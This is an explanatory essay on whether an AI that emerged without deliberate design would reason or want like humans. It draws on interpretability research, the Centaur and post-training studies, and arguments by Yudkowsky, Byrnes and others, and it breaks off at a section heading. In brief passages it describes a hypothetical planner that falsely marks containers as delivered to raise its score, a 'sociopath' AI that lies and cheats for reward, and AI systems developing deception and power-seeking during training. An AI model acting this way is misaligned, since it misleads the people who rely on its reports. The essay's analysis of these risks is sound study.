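# Would an AI that nobody deliberately designed think or want like a human?

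## What would it mean for an AI to emerge without being designed?

An artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine, nearly always a computer program, that can do things that would otherwise take a thinking person. One might come about in two broadly different ways. Engineers can set out to copy human thinking, by simulating a brain in detail or by training a program on so much human writing that it writes as people do. An AI can also emerge as a by-product, when engineers build a system to manage a telephone network or win a game, or run thousands of programs side by side, and the result is a mind that none of them intended. A working copy of human thinking should resemble the original in some respects, but it is harder to say what a by-product would be like, since it isn't copied from anything.

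In the by-product case, called unplanned emergence, a capability, a goal or a whole agent appears that no designer specified or intended. An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal.

Discussions of such machines often conflate intelligence, goals and consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards in varied circumstances, whether or not it feels any desire. We can test for a goal by adding an obstacle. A hungry dog will go round a wall to reach food, whereas a ball rolling downhill will stop at the wall. Consciousness is felt experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks.

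An example from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) separates the last two. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, a fictional philosopher describes a potato in a dark cellar whose shoots crawl towards the light. He says it "knows perfectly well what he wants and how to get it". By the definition above, the potato has a modest goal. The philosopher goes further and asks what consciousness is, if this isn't it. But we can accept that the potato has a goal without deciding whether it feels anything, and the same is true of machines. Whether an undesigned AI would think or want like a human is a question about intelligence and goals, and it would matter just as much if the machine felt nothing.

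### Degrees of design

At one end of the range, a programmer writes every instruction by hand. When a video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it does so because someone programmed it to. Both examples come from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, on how little anyone understands the inside of modern AI.

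Most current AI comes from deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance on a measure that people have chosen. In an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though nobody codes either detector.

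A language model is a neural network that people train to predict text. In the first stage, pretraining, the network starts with random weights and receives a stretch of text, mostly human writing, with the next word missing. (Strictly, it is the next token, which may be only part of a word.) It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that really came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right word. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. At 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody enters any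 facts about France, but a network gets lower penalties if its weights have come to hold some geography, grammar and arithmetic.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start by training the model on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want, which helps to settle its persona, the character it acts as. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, however the model produced it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in the initial training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from the later stages and from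 extra computing at the time of use. This shift matters for any comparison with people because reinforcement learning rewards results, rather than a match with human text as pretraining does.

Amodei writes that the makers of a model choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. The mechanisms that do the model's thinking "emerge organically from these ingredients", and he compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and puts up the trellis but can't dictate where each leaf goes. The comparison is fair as long as readers remember that the makers' choices considerably limit what can emerge.

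Trained networks also have properties that nobody asked for. A clear example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which researchers traced the internal steps of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple tasks. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer, the other worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such help.

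That sum shows why we need to distinguish two kinds of likeness to humans. Behavioural likeness means giving the same answers as people, or making the same choices and errors. Likeness of mechanism means reaching those answers by similar internal steps. The model behaved like a person, even in how it described its own method, but it did not use the schoolbook procedure. This leaves open whether its procedure resembles the quick estimates people make in their heads.

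The same study found that the model planned ahead when writing verse. After the researchers gave it a line ending in "grab it", the concept "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. They had expected to show that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit"; when they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Because the intervention changed the outcome, this is better evidence than a correlation. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and it cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

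The case furthest from deliberate design is an agent that nobody meant to create. One version is a learned optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one its makers trained it on. Amodei thinks the nature of training makes it possible for AI systems to develop on their own an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He also calls the theoretical arguments for this vague, and has some sympathy both with the people they convince and with those who laugh at them. The trick for adding numbers shows that training a system for a score can produce mechanisms nobody asked for. It doesn't show that training can produce a goal, which is a much bigger thing.

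### Four origins

An AI's origin affects what anyone can predict about it, and there are four worth keeping apart.

When people build an AI by imitating humans, they choose what to copy and how to measure the closeness of the copy. The main current example is pretraining on human text. Brain emulation, a detailed simulation of an actual brain, would be a much stricter form of imitation. When an AI is trained on text, people don't choose the internal method it uses to imitate humans. They also have limited control over which human traits it picks up, because a body of writing large enough to teach a network chemistry also contains many examples of vanity and arithmetic mistakes.

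**By-product of training.** People choose a task, a score and a training procedure, but they don't choose the system's strategy or any habits and goals that form during training. This happens, for example, when they reward a network for winning a game and give it no human games to learn from. Current language models belong under both headings, because their pretraining is imitation and their two-track addition is a by-product of it.

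**Selection among self-copying programs.** If programs copy themselves and the copies vary, the ones that copy best become common, even if nothing scores them. How much people contribute varies between experiments. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, a simulated computer for which the researcher Thomas Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. He let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time, and parasites that he had not written appeared among them.

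Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *Computational Life* (2024), also removed the ancestor. They filled several simulated environments with random programs, none of which copied itself, and set no explicit measure of fitness. Self-copying programs still tended to arise through random interactions and self-modification, even without background mutation, and increasingly complex dynamics followed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the experiment ran on a fixed interpreter, the program that determines what each instruction does, so people had still chosen the rules, though not the self-copying programs that arose under them. Such work makes it credible that copying, and selection with it, can start without a designer, but getting from there to anything intelligent is a much longer step.

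An AI might emerge without being designed through interaction among many systems. People would choose the parts and the rules by which the parts exchange messages, but nobody would choose what the whole does. *Is AI Dangerous?*, a Scientific American blog post from the mid-2010s, doubts that strong AI (roughly, AI equal to the human mind) could be built purely step by step. It raises the possibility that people might instead have to create the general conditions and let it arise on its own, perhaps amid internet traffic. The post offers this as a conjecture and admits that nobody knows.

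The origins can also occur in sequence. A company might pretrain a model on human text, reward it for results, and then release ten thousand copies to trade with one another. Three of the four origins would have shaped whatever emerged.

### Butler's machines and Heinlein's computer

The idea is older than modern computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* suggests that usefulness to man has shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Engineers design each watch and steam engine, but they keep and improve on what serves them, and over the generations a "mechanical kingdom" develops in a direction that no engineer picked. Butler supposed that this process would eventually produce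 man's successor.

Butler also described what the successor would want. The machines in his letter will have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they will treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they will depend on human labour for upkeep and reproduction. He then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

Butler recalled in a later preface that this letter was the first part of *Erewhon* to be written. The novel gives the argument to a philosopher in an imaginary country, and the successor he describes is stranger than the calm one in the letter. *The Book of the Machines* raises the possibility of a new phase of mind, as different from the known ones as an animal's is from a vegetable's, and so foreign that human experience gives "no help towards conceiving its nature".

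The next chapter, *The Machines*, addresses an obvious objection, that machines exist only because they serve human wants and so must always remain servants. The philosopher answers that the service has become mutual, and that people without machines would die out within weeks. Machines can't struggle against one another as animals do, but people struggle on their behalf, since anyone who keeps an inferior machine falls behind competitors who don't. He answers the complaint that machines have no reproductive system by pointing out that red clover needs the bumble bee to reproduce, yet nobody says clover has no reproductive system. He adds that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", each part of which has its own makers. The chapter is satire, and some of the biology is playful, but the distinction between designing each machine and designing the course of their development still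 holds, and the idea of selection as an origin depends on it.

A century later, Robert Heinlein told the other classic version in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). The authority that runs a lunar colony installs a computer to calculate the flight paths of cargo ships. The job takes up less than one per cent of the computer's time, so the authority keeps adding memory, neural nets, a supply of random numbers and control of other computers. By the third year, the machine has one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has neurons, by Heinlein's figure. The narrator, a repairman who calls the machine Mike, says it then "woke up".

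People chose everything that went into Mike, the computer in Heinlein's novel, but nobody set out to create a mind. The narrator stresses that Mike has no inborn traits and no human rearing, and almost certainly no instincts. Yet Mike makes jokes, sulks and gets lonely. In one prank, he issues a janitor a pay cheque for ten million billion dollars too much. Heinlein needed a character that readers would like, so Mike's personality isn't evidence about real machines. Even within the story, imitation could explain much of Mike's human sense of humour, since he reads endlessly and composes a riddle of his own by analysing 3,207 riddles already in his files.

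### Reasoning like us and wanting what we want

The repairman also notices that he can chat with Mike and follow the computer's reasoning about what makes a joke funny, but that its next joke might be to leave the oxygen out of the air supply one night. Whether an AI would reason as people do is a separate question from whether it would want what people want. The two are easy to confuse because the people we meet in daily life do both. Yet even people who reason in much the same way can want opposite results, as two lawyers on opposite sides of a case do.

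A shipping company might have an AI planner that thinks much as a good human dispatcher does. It relies on rules of thumb, breaks hard problems into easier ones and gives too much weight to last week's storm. A dispatcher would recognise every step of its reasoning. But its training rewarded it for the number of containers on the "delivered" list, and it aims to make that list longer. When a strike closes the port, the same kind of reasoning leads it to list containers as delivered while they are still at sea.

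Suppose a program controls a river town's flood gates. Through storms, droughts and broken pumps, it works to keep houses dry and residents alive, and it sacrifices everything else to those goals, as the residents would. But it reasons in an unfamiliar way, comparing forty years of river readings all at once, and no engineer can break the process into steps or see why it opens a gate on a cloudless day. An engineer choosing between this program and one with familiar reasoning but different goals would trust the wrong one if they judged by how familiar the reasoning looked.

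## Would an AI built to imitate people think like them?

People who expect an AI to resemble us often rely on an argument that they leave half spoken. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. Human ways of thinking produce what people say, write and choose.
2. Training an AI to imitate people makes it produce what people would produce, even in situations that its training did not cover.
3. A system that produces what people produce, over a wide enough range of situations, must work roughly as people work.
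4. So an AI that imitates people well enough thinks roughly as they do.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and experiments can test the second. The third is the problem because it relies on inferring how a thing works from what it produces. A tide table gives the height of the sea at Dover next Tuesday, but it doesn't reproduce the moon's pull on the water.

Still, psychologists make the same kind of inference all the time, since they can't watch anyone reason. They design tasks in which different ways of thinking lead to different choices. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally lands on the other one. Suppose the red ship lands on the blue ship's planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever choice last led to treasure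 will take the red ship again. A player who considers where each ship usually goes will switch to the blue ship, because it is more likely to return to that planet. A series of such choices reveals something about the player's method. If an AI matched people on hundreds of tasks like this, fewer explanations of its success would remain, though there could still be many.

How much the argument relies on that inference depends on whether the builders copy the brain's structure, the way it learns, or only what people say and do.

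### Copying the brain, its way of learning, or its output

Whole brain emulation would begin with a scan detailed enough to record a particular brain's cells and their connections. Engineers would copy the brain's workings directly instead of inferring them from its output. Even people who warn against seeing human traits in AI tend to make an exception for emulations. *Is there a danger in anthropomorphizing AIs?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, predicts that a faithful emulation would be fairly human at first but might diverge depending on its surroundings and any changes people made to it. That seems right, since an emulated person could run at a hundred times normal speed, without a body and alongside dozens of copies of herself, and no human has lived in those conditions.

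Nobody has emulated a human brain or knows how detailed the scan would have to be. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, doubt that anyone can replicate such a complicated system without first knowing how it works. People can light a fire without knowing any chemistry, they write, but they can't build a human-level mind by accident and then take it apart to find out how we work. Emulation assumes that a good enough scan can make up for not having that understanding. They also complain that AI researchers conflate human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, such as motivation and stress. An emulation would copy both. If they are right about what a human-like psychology involves, the emulation could suffer and would probably fear death.

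An AI that learned the way the brain does could think like a human without wanting what humans want. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can deal with about as wide a range of problems as people can). He assumes that someone has discovered how the human cortex and related areas produce intelligence, and has written software that learns the same way. Such a system would build a model of the world, plan with it, and come to favour whatever its reward function scored highly. In his account, innate drives do this scoring in people, so that eating feels good when we are hungry. The software's programmers could write any reward function they liked into its source code.

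A brain-like AGI could therefore learn and plan much as we do but have none of our fellow feeling. Byrnes starts from that case, a "ruthless sociopath AI" that lies and cheats to get its reward, and asks what drives the programmers should give it instead. He proposes two human ones, pleasure in thinking that a friend is happy and pleasure in thinking that a friend approves of us. With only the first drive, he fears, an AI might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that would maximise pleasure. The second drive counteracts this because it makes people proud of being honest and helpful. He would leave out the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and taste for picking fights.

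Even an AI with a perfect copy of people's good drives might not behave like a good person. Byrnes notes that human drives have always operated in a human body, inside a human culture, at human speed. He worries that people's honesty may depend partly on some chance of being caught, which would disappear for a sufficiently powerful AI, though he argues both sides of that question. Nobody has built such a machine, and the argument rests on his own sketch of how human social drives work, which he says needs much more scrutiny. But the possibility is coherent, and it is the clearest example of human reasoning without human wants.

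*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common remark that large language models (LLMs) learn from human thoughts. They learn from logs of human thoughts, which contain much less. For example, a novelist may spend a morning deciding whether a character should die, and the log of that morning contains only the sentence "The uncle recovered." The essay imagines a different model that learns to predict the next stretch of a brain scan instead of the next word. That model would presumably have less freedom in how it matched people, because it would have to predict the novelist's thinking as well as the sentence. Actual language models have to match only the text, so the argument from imitation depends heavily on its third premise.

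### A model trained on psychology experiments

The most ambitious test of how closely a language model can match people is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025). The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The extra training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. It trained the model to predict only the words that recorded participants' choices, not other text such as the instructions.

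One sample item offers a choice between an 80 per cent chance of four points and a guaranteed three points. The first option is worth more on average (0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points), but the participant takes the guaranteed three. A model does well on this test by predicting what the participant chose, whether or not it was the better choice.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it with the same −log *p* penalty used in pretraining, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, or about 56 per cent. Specialised models, which psychologists had built for one kind of task each, averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama came close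 to these specialised models even though it had learned mainly from ordinary text.

The researchers also had Centaur play whole experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back in, because predicting the next choice is easier when the model is given all the earlier ones. On a gambling task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, it averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78. On the two-step task, its runs varied as people's do. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, some followed the map of routes, and others mixed the two. In another test, Centaur predicted players' moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy when the players were people, but only 35 per cent when they were artificial agents with matching statistics. People in the original study had also predicted human players better than artificial ones.

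Centaur also handled some experiments outside its training. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, it scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. On law school admission test questions, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92, although the researchers had deliberately kept that kind of logical reasoning out of the training data. The model's internal activity also became slightly better at predicting human brain activity, but in a test with people reading short sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007, which is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

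Critics soon suspected a shortcut. People's choices in an experiment tend to follow patterns, and a model might predict the next key press from the previous ones without using anything the participant saw. Two teams reported in 2025 that most of Centaur's accuracy survived when they removed the instructions or left only the history of choices, but each had looked at just four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained in the same way. They removed information from the transcripts bit by bit and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing was left:

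*R* = (ln *k* − loss after removal) / (ln *k* − original loss)

Here *k* is the number of possible responses, and ln *k* is the loss from guessing at random. With two options, ln *k* is about 0.69. If a model's loss rose from 0.44 to 0.50, *R* would be 0.19/0.25, or about 0.76, so the model would have kept about three quarters of its advantage over random guessing.

Averaged over 27 experiments, *R* was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also hid the details of what participants saw, replacing a particular shape with "a shape" and a particular score with "some points". It was −0.26 when only the choices were left. A negative value means the models did worse than random guessing. The models evidently needed information about what the participant had seen, so the simple version of the shortcut theory fails, at least for these models.

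The researchers also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, since order carries no information there. It changed them a good deal in a task about taking money now or later, where each offer depends on the previous answer, so the models were using order when it was informative.

Yet Oh and Gobet don't claim that such models think like people. They write that the models "commit to no mechanism" and don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is blunter and says Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". It argues that the same method could fit any data with some regularity in it, including data that no human produced. That's a fair point, and the tests on shuffled and masked transcripts don't answer it. They show that a model uses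 the same information as the participant, but two very different procedures can use the same information. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes detecting such differences with a ratio that rises above one when a model matches human output but departs from the constraints that theories of human learning would put on it.

Another result from Oh and Gobet bears on the second premise, that imitation carries over to new situations. Their eight models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. On the kinds of experiment they had trained on, the models scored almost alike, between 0.509 and 0.537. On eighteen new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Testing only on familiar tasks would have made the models seem equally human.

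### Shared mistakes

An AI's mistakes are better evidence of whether it thinks like a person than its correct answers are. Any sound method of adding will give the right total, but two students who make the same odd error have probably worked the same way, or copied. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, since the bat then costs $1.05. An AI that also answered "ten cents" would seem to be jumping to conclusions as we do.

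Earlier language models made human-like mistakes of this general kind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) review that work in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* and report that the biases tended to fade in newer models, which had more training after pretraining and gave more rational answers. If the errors had been built into the way these networks compute, more training might not have removed them so readily.

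A model might also give human-like answers because it copied them. Human writing contains many examples of people falling for trick puzzles, and of others explaining the mistake. A model could learn both the wrong and the right answers from this writing, without the haste that can lead people to the wrong ones.

### The assistant as a character

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues argued in a 2023 paper on role play that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. They described a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. It is playing the part of a person who has chosen something, such as a teapot, and answers accordingly, but it need not have chosen anything itself. If the user regenerates its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier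 answers. A model that can make private notes could avoid this by writing the object down.

Researchers at Anthropic described a fuller version, the persona selection model, in 2026. According to this account, a network that learns to predict human writing has to learn to portray the people who write it and the people they write about. Later training selects one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. If this is right, asking what such a character would do is a good way to predict what the assistant will do, and the assistant should often behave like a human because it is based on human writing. The account may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more generally.

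A model can sound like a certain kind of person without being any better at predicting what a particular person of that kind will do. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, their 2026 dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, which often includes details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. They put these details before each participant's transcript, written as an interview, and checked whether the model then predicted that person's choices better. The details made almost no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models.

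### How a model adds 36 and 59

The persona account concerns the character a model presents. The computation that produces that character can be quite different. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku did a sum along two paths, but its explanation described the method taught in school.

Most people learn at school to add numbers from right to left. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

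One of the model's two paths estimated the rough size of the sum. A number in the thirties plus a number near sixty comes to somewhere in the nineties. Suppose this narrowed the answer to the range from 88 to 97. The other path used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

The combination works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate within about five of the sum is enough to identify it. No step carries a 1; the estimate rules out 85 instead.

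If the estimate came out ten too low, the model would answer 85, as would a child who forgot to carry. The researchers didn't report this error, but the possibility shows why making the same mistake as a person can't prove that the model uses the same method.

The persona account explains why the model described carrying the 1, since a helpful character drawn from human writing explains a sum as people in that writing do. People also often give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer, and an adult who adds quickly by thinking "ninety-something, ends in five" is doing something rather like what the model did. So the case shows that a human-like explanation doesn't guarantee a human-like procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure is alien.

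### Predicting people without resembling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the third premise in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of advanced AI. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she would start to confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Training that rewarded good predictions would therefore keep her sober. In the same way, they argue, a network that learns to predict many different people should become good at predicting people, which is not the same as being a person.

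People predict one another partly by putting themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a network wouldn't necessarily learn to do the same. They say the method works for us because we all have much the same brain and can use our own as a template. A language model starts out with nothing like a human mind, so it has to find some way of predicting anger from scratch, and they see no reason why the best way would be to become angry.

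Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author of the page could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. Yudkowsky concludes that, since the model's task is both different from being a human and harder, it would be surprising if the model ended up thinking as humans do. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people do much worse than the models at a word-guessing game, which also suggests that the models aren't simply doing what people do.

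In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that an AI must be cold or rigid, which they consider the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism. They suggest asking what behaviour would help the system succeed. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that learning from people makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but they find this only slightly reassuring.

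Their objection is also not that a language model is "just" a text predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that people who use that word to dismiss these models need to justify it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that a person predicts the next sensation on the same level that an AI predicts the next word. Knowing what a person or an AI learns to predict isn't enough to tell us how they predict it.

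The best reply to the objection is Jan Kulveit's comment on Yudkowsky's post. Yudkowsky's argument fits a predictor with unlimited resources, but real networks have limited ones. Kulveit divides human errors into random and systematic ones. Predicting the random ones would take too much computation, so a network shouldn't use its capacity on them. He suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic error will often be to run the process that produced it. A network that had to predict thousands of students' wrong answers to subtraction problems might well learn the students' faulty procedure, because one procedure takes less capacity to store than thousands of separate mistakes. By this reasoning, a limited predictor can come to think like us in some respects and very differently in others.

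Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the same post. He agreed that a language model is a predictor and that we should expect it to think in ways very unlike humans. But he asked whether it does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. To test this, he suggested asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict how a person would reason step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for us.

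Kulveit's and Christiano's arguments don't show that imitating people generally makes an AI think like them. The actress example shows that predicting people doesn't have to make a system like them, and the factoring example shows that it sometimes can't. But the arguments do let researchers ask the question about each ability separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku had not copied the schoolbook steps for two-digit addition. Copying is much more plausible for reasoning that people write out line by line, because the steps themselves are in the text.

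### What reward does to the likeness

A 2024 comment on the LessWrong version of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that the whole dispute concerned a model that learns only from human text, and that developers had moved on to other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning matters most here because it rewards a model for its results.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post used chess to illustrate the difference. Suppose a model learned to predict moves from every game ever played between humans. It would need to understand chess extremely well to predict a world champion's moves, but it would be learning to play like a human. A program trained to win would beat it easily, and training to win doesn't favor a human style unless that style helps. Someone replied that the move-predicting model might play better if asked for a game that White wins, because game records often name the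 winner first.

A toy calculation shows how quickly reward can shift a model's habits. Suppose a pretrained model attempts a set of maths problems. In 95 per cent of attempts it writes like a textbook and gets 30 per cent right; in the other 5 per cent it uses a strange private shorthand and gets 60 per cent right. Each round of training keeps only the correct attempts and teaches the model to use the two styles in the proportions found among them. Because the shorthand succeeds twice as often, the odds in its favour double every round, from 1:19 to 2:19, then 4:19. After five rounds they are 32:19, and the model uses shorthand in about 63 per cent of its attempts, even though the scoring depends only on whether the answers are correct. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also favour the style that succeeds more often.

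In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first being shown sample solutions by people. R1-Zero became good at mathematics and wrote long chains of reasoning, but these were hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly.

Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper has the broadest measurements. It compares pretrained models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with versions that developers had trained further. In one of the experiments, participants saw compound words and pressed a key to show whether each was a real English word. A model's penalty is larger when it gives a lower probability to the participant's actual response, so being right about English can make a model worse at predicting people. In the sample transcript,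 someone correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and then wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model that gives this mistake a probability of 0.2 receives a penalty of 1.6, while one that gives it 0.02, because "seaplane" plainly is a word, receives 3.9.

Further training made the models less like people in almost every comparison. Similarity fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in those trained to reason step by step. Both drops are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but they have been growing. In the Qwen family, instruction training reduced similarity by 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people. The drops were largest in language and reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that pretrained models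 pick up human rules of thumb and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

They found that overconfidence can't account for all of the loss. If assistants did worse only because they gave more confident answers, which are penalized heavily when people vary, their top guesses would still have matched people as often as before. Instead, they matched less often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, however, since developers usually combine it with other training.

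Oh and Gobet doubt that reinforcement learning can produce new ways of thinking, because they think it mostly shifts probability among behaviours the pretrained model already had. In the toy calculation, too, the shorthand could spread only because the model already used it 5 per cent of the time. But a model that comes to use the shorthand in most of its attempts still reasons very differently from before.

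Whether extra training makes a model less like people depends on what the training rewards. Because Centaur's extra training targeted human choices, it came out 0.28 standard deviations closer to people than before on experiments outside its training set. Reinforcement learning can also target human choices. Oh and Gobet report that a model trained this way on records of people choosing between gambles learned to reason in writing before it answered, which made it better at predicting what people would pick.

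## Does the range of possible minds make an undesigned AI alien?

An AI trained on human writing has at least one reason to resemble people. An AI that arose without a human model would lack that reason, and some writers expect it to be alien, meaning unlike us in how it reasons, what it wants, or both. They argue that human minds are a tiny part of the range of minds that could exist, so a mind that nobody modelled on us would almost certainly fall outside that part.

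### A map with people as a dot

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist. According to Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman's 1984 paper called for more systematic thinking about minds that drew on what researchers had learned from animals and computers. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) applies the phrase broadly, including extraterrestrials and creatures that could have evolved but never did.

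Sloman expected many sharp breaks between things with minds and things without them, rather than a single dividing line or a smooth gradation. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists fifteen distinctions he proposed, such as whether a system can form a picture of other minds and whether it can put off pursuing a goal. A system could have the first ability and lack the second, so we can't rank minds on one scale from less to more human.

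In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against treating AIs as one kind of thing. He calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question because it makes this mistake. Humans are one kind of thing because we all share a brain architecture, but he compares "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He argues that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share the enzyme ATP synthase. He pictures humanity as a dot in the space of possible minds, surrounded by a region of cleverer minds that we would still recognise as people, with mostly stranger minds beyond it.

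He supports this with arithmetic. If a trillion yes-or-no digits are enough to specify a mind, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion such minds. A claim that *all* of them have some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* has it has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about AI, including both "every AI would care about people" and "no AI would ever care about people". Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point with a billion design choices, and adds that we can still think about what *most* designs would be like. That is difficult because "most" can mean several things.

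Yampolskiy tries to define the range of possible minds precisely. He treats every mind as a program, which can be written as a string of binary digits and therefore as a whole number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one with a favourite number, copies it, and raises the copy's favourite number by one. This can be repeated forever, and each repetition produces a new mind. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a finite group in this infinite set, and he expects the study of the set to highlight "the inhumanity of most possible minds".

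The proof also works if it starts with a human mind, which Yampolskiy accepts a program could accurately simulate. If a simulated woman's favourite number is 7, changing it to 8, then 9, and so on gives infinitely many minds that differ from hers only in that respect. So the set contains infinitely many human-like minds and infinitely many others, and dividing one infinity by the other doesn't give the fraction that are human-like.

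It is also impossible to draw a mind from an infinite list with an equal chance for each. The chances must add up to 1, but equal chances would add up to infinity if they were above zero, and to zero if they were zero. Any way of drawing a mind therefore has to favour some over others. Yampolskiy leaves the probability distribution over minds to a future science he calls "intellectology", but without that distribution nobody can say that a new mind would probably be inhuman.

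### Any goal with any intelligence

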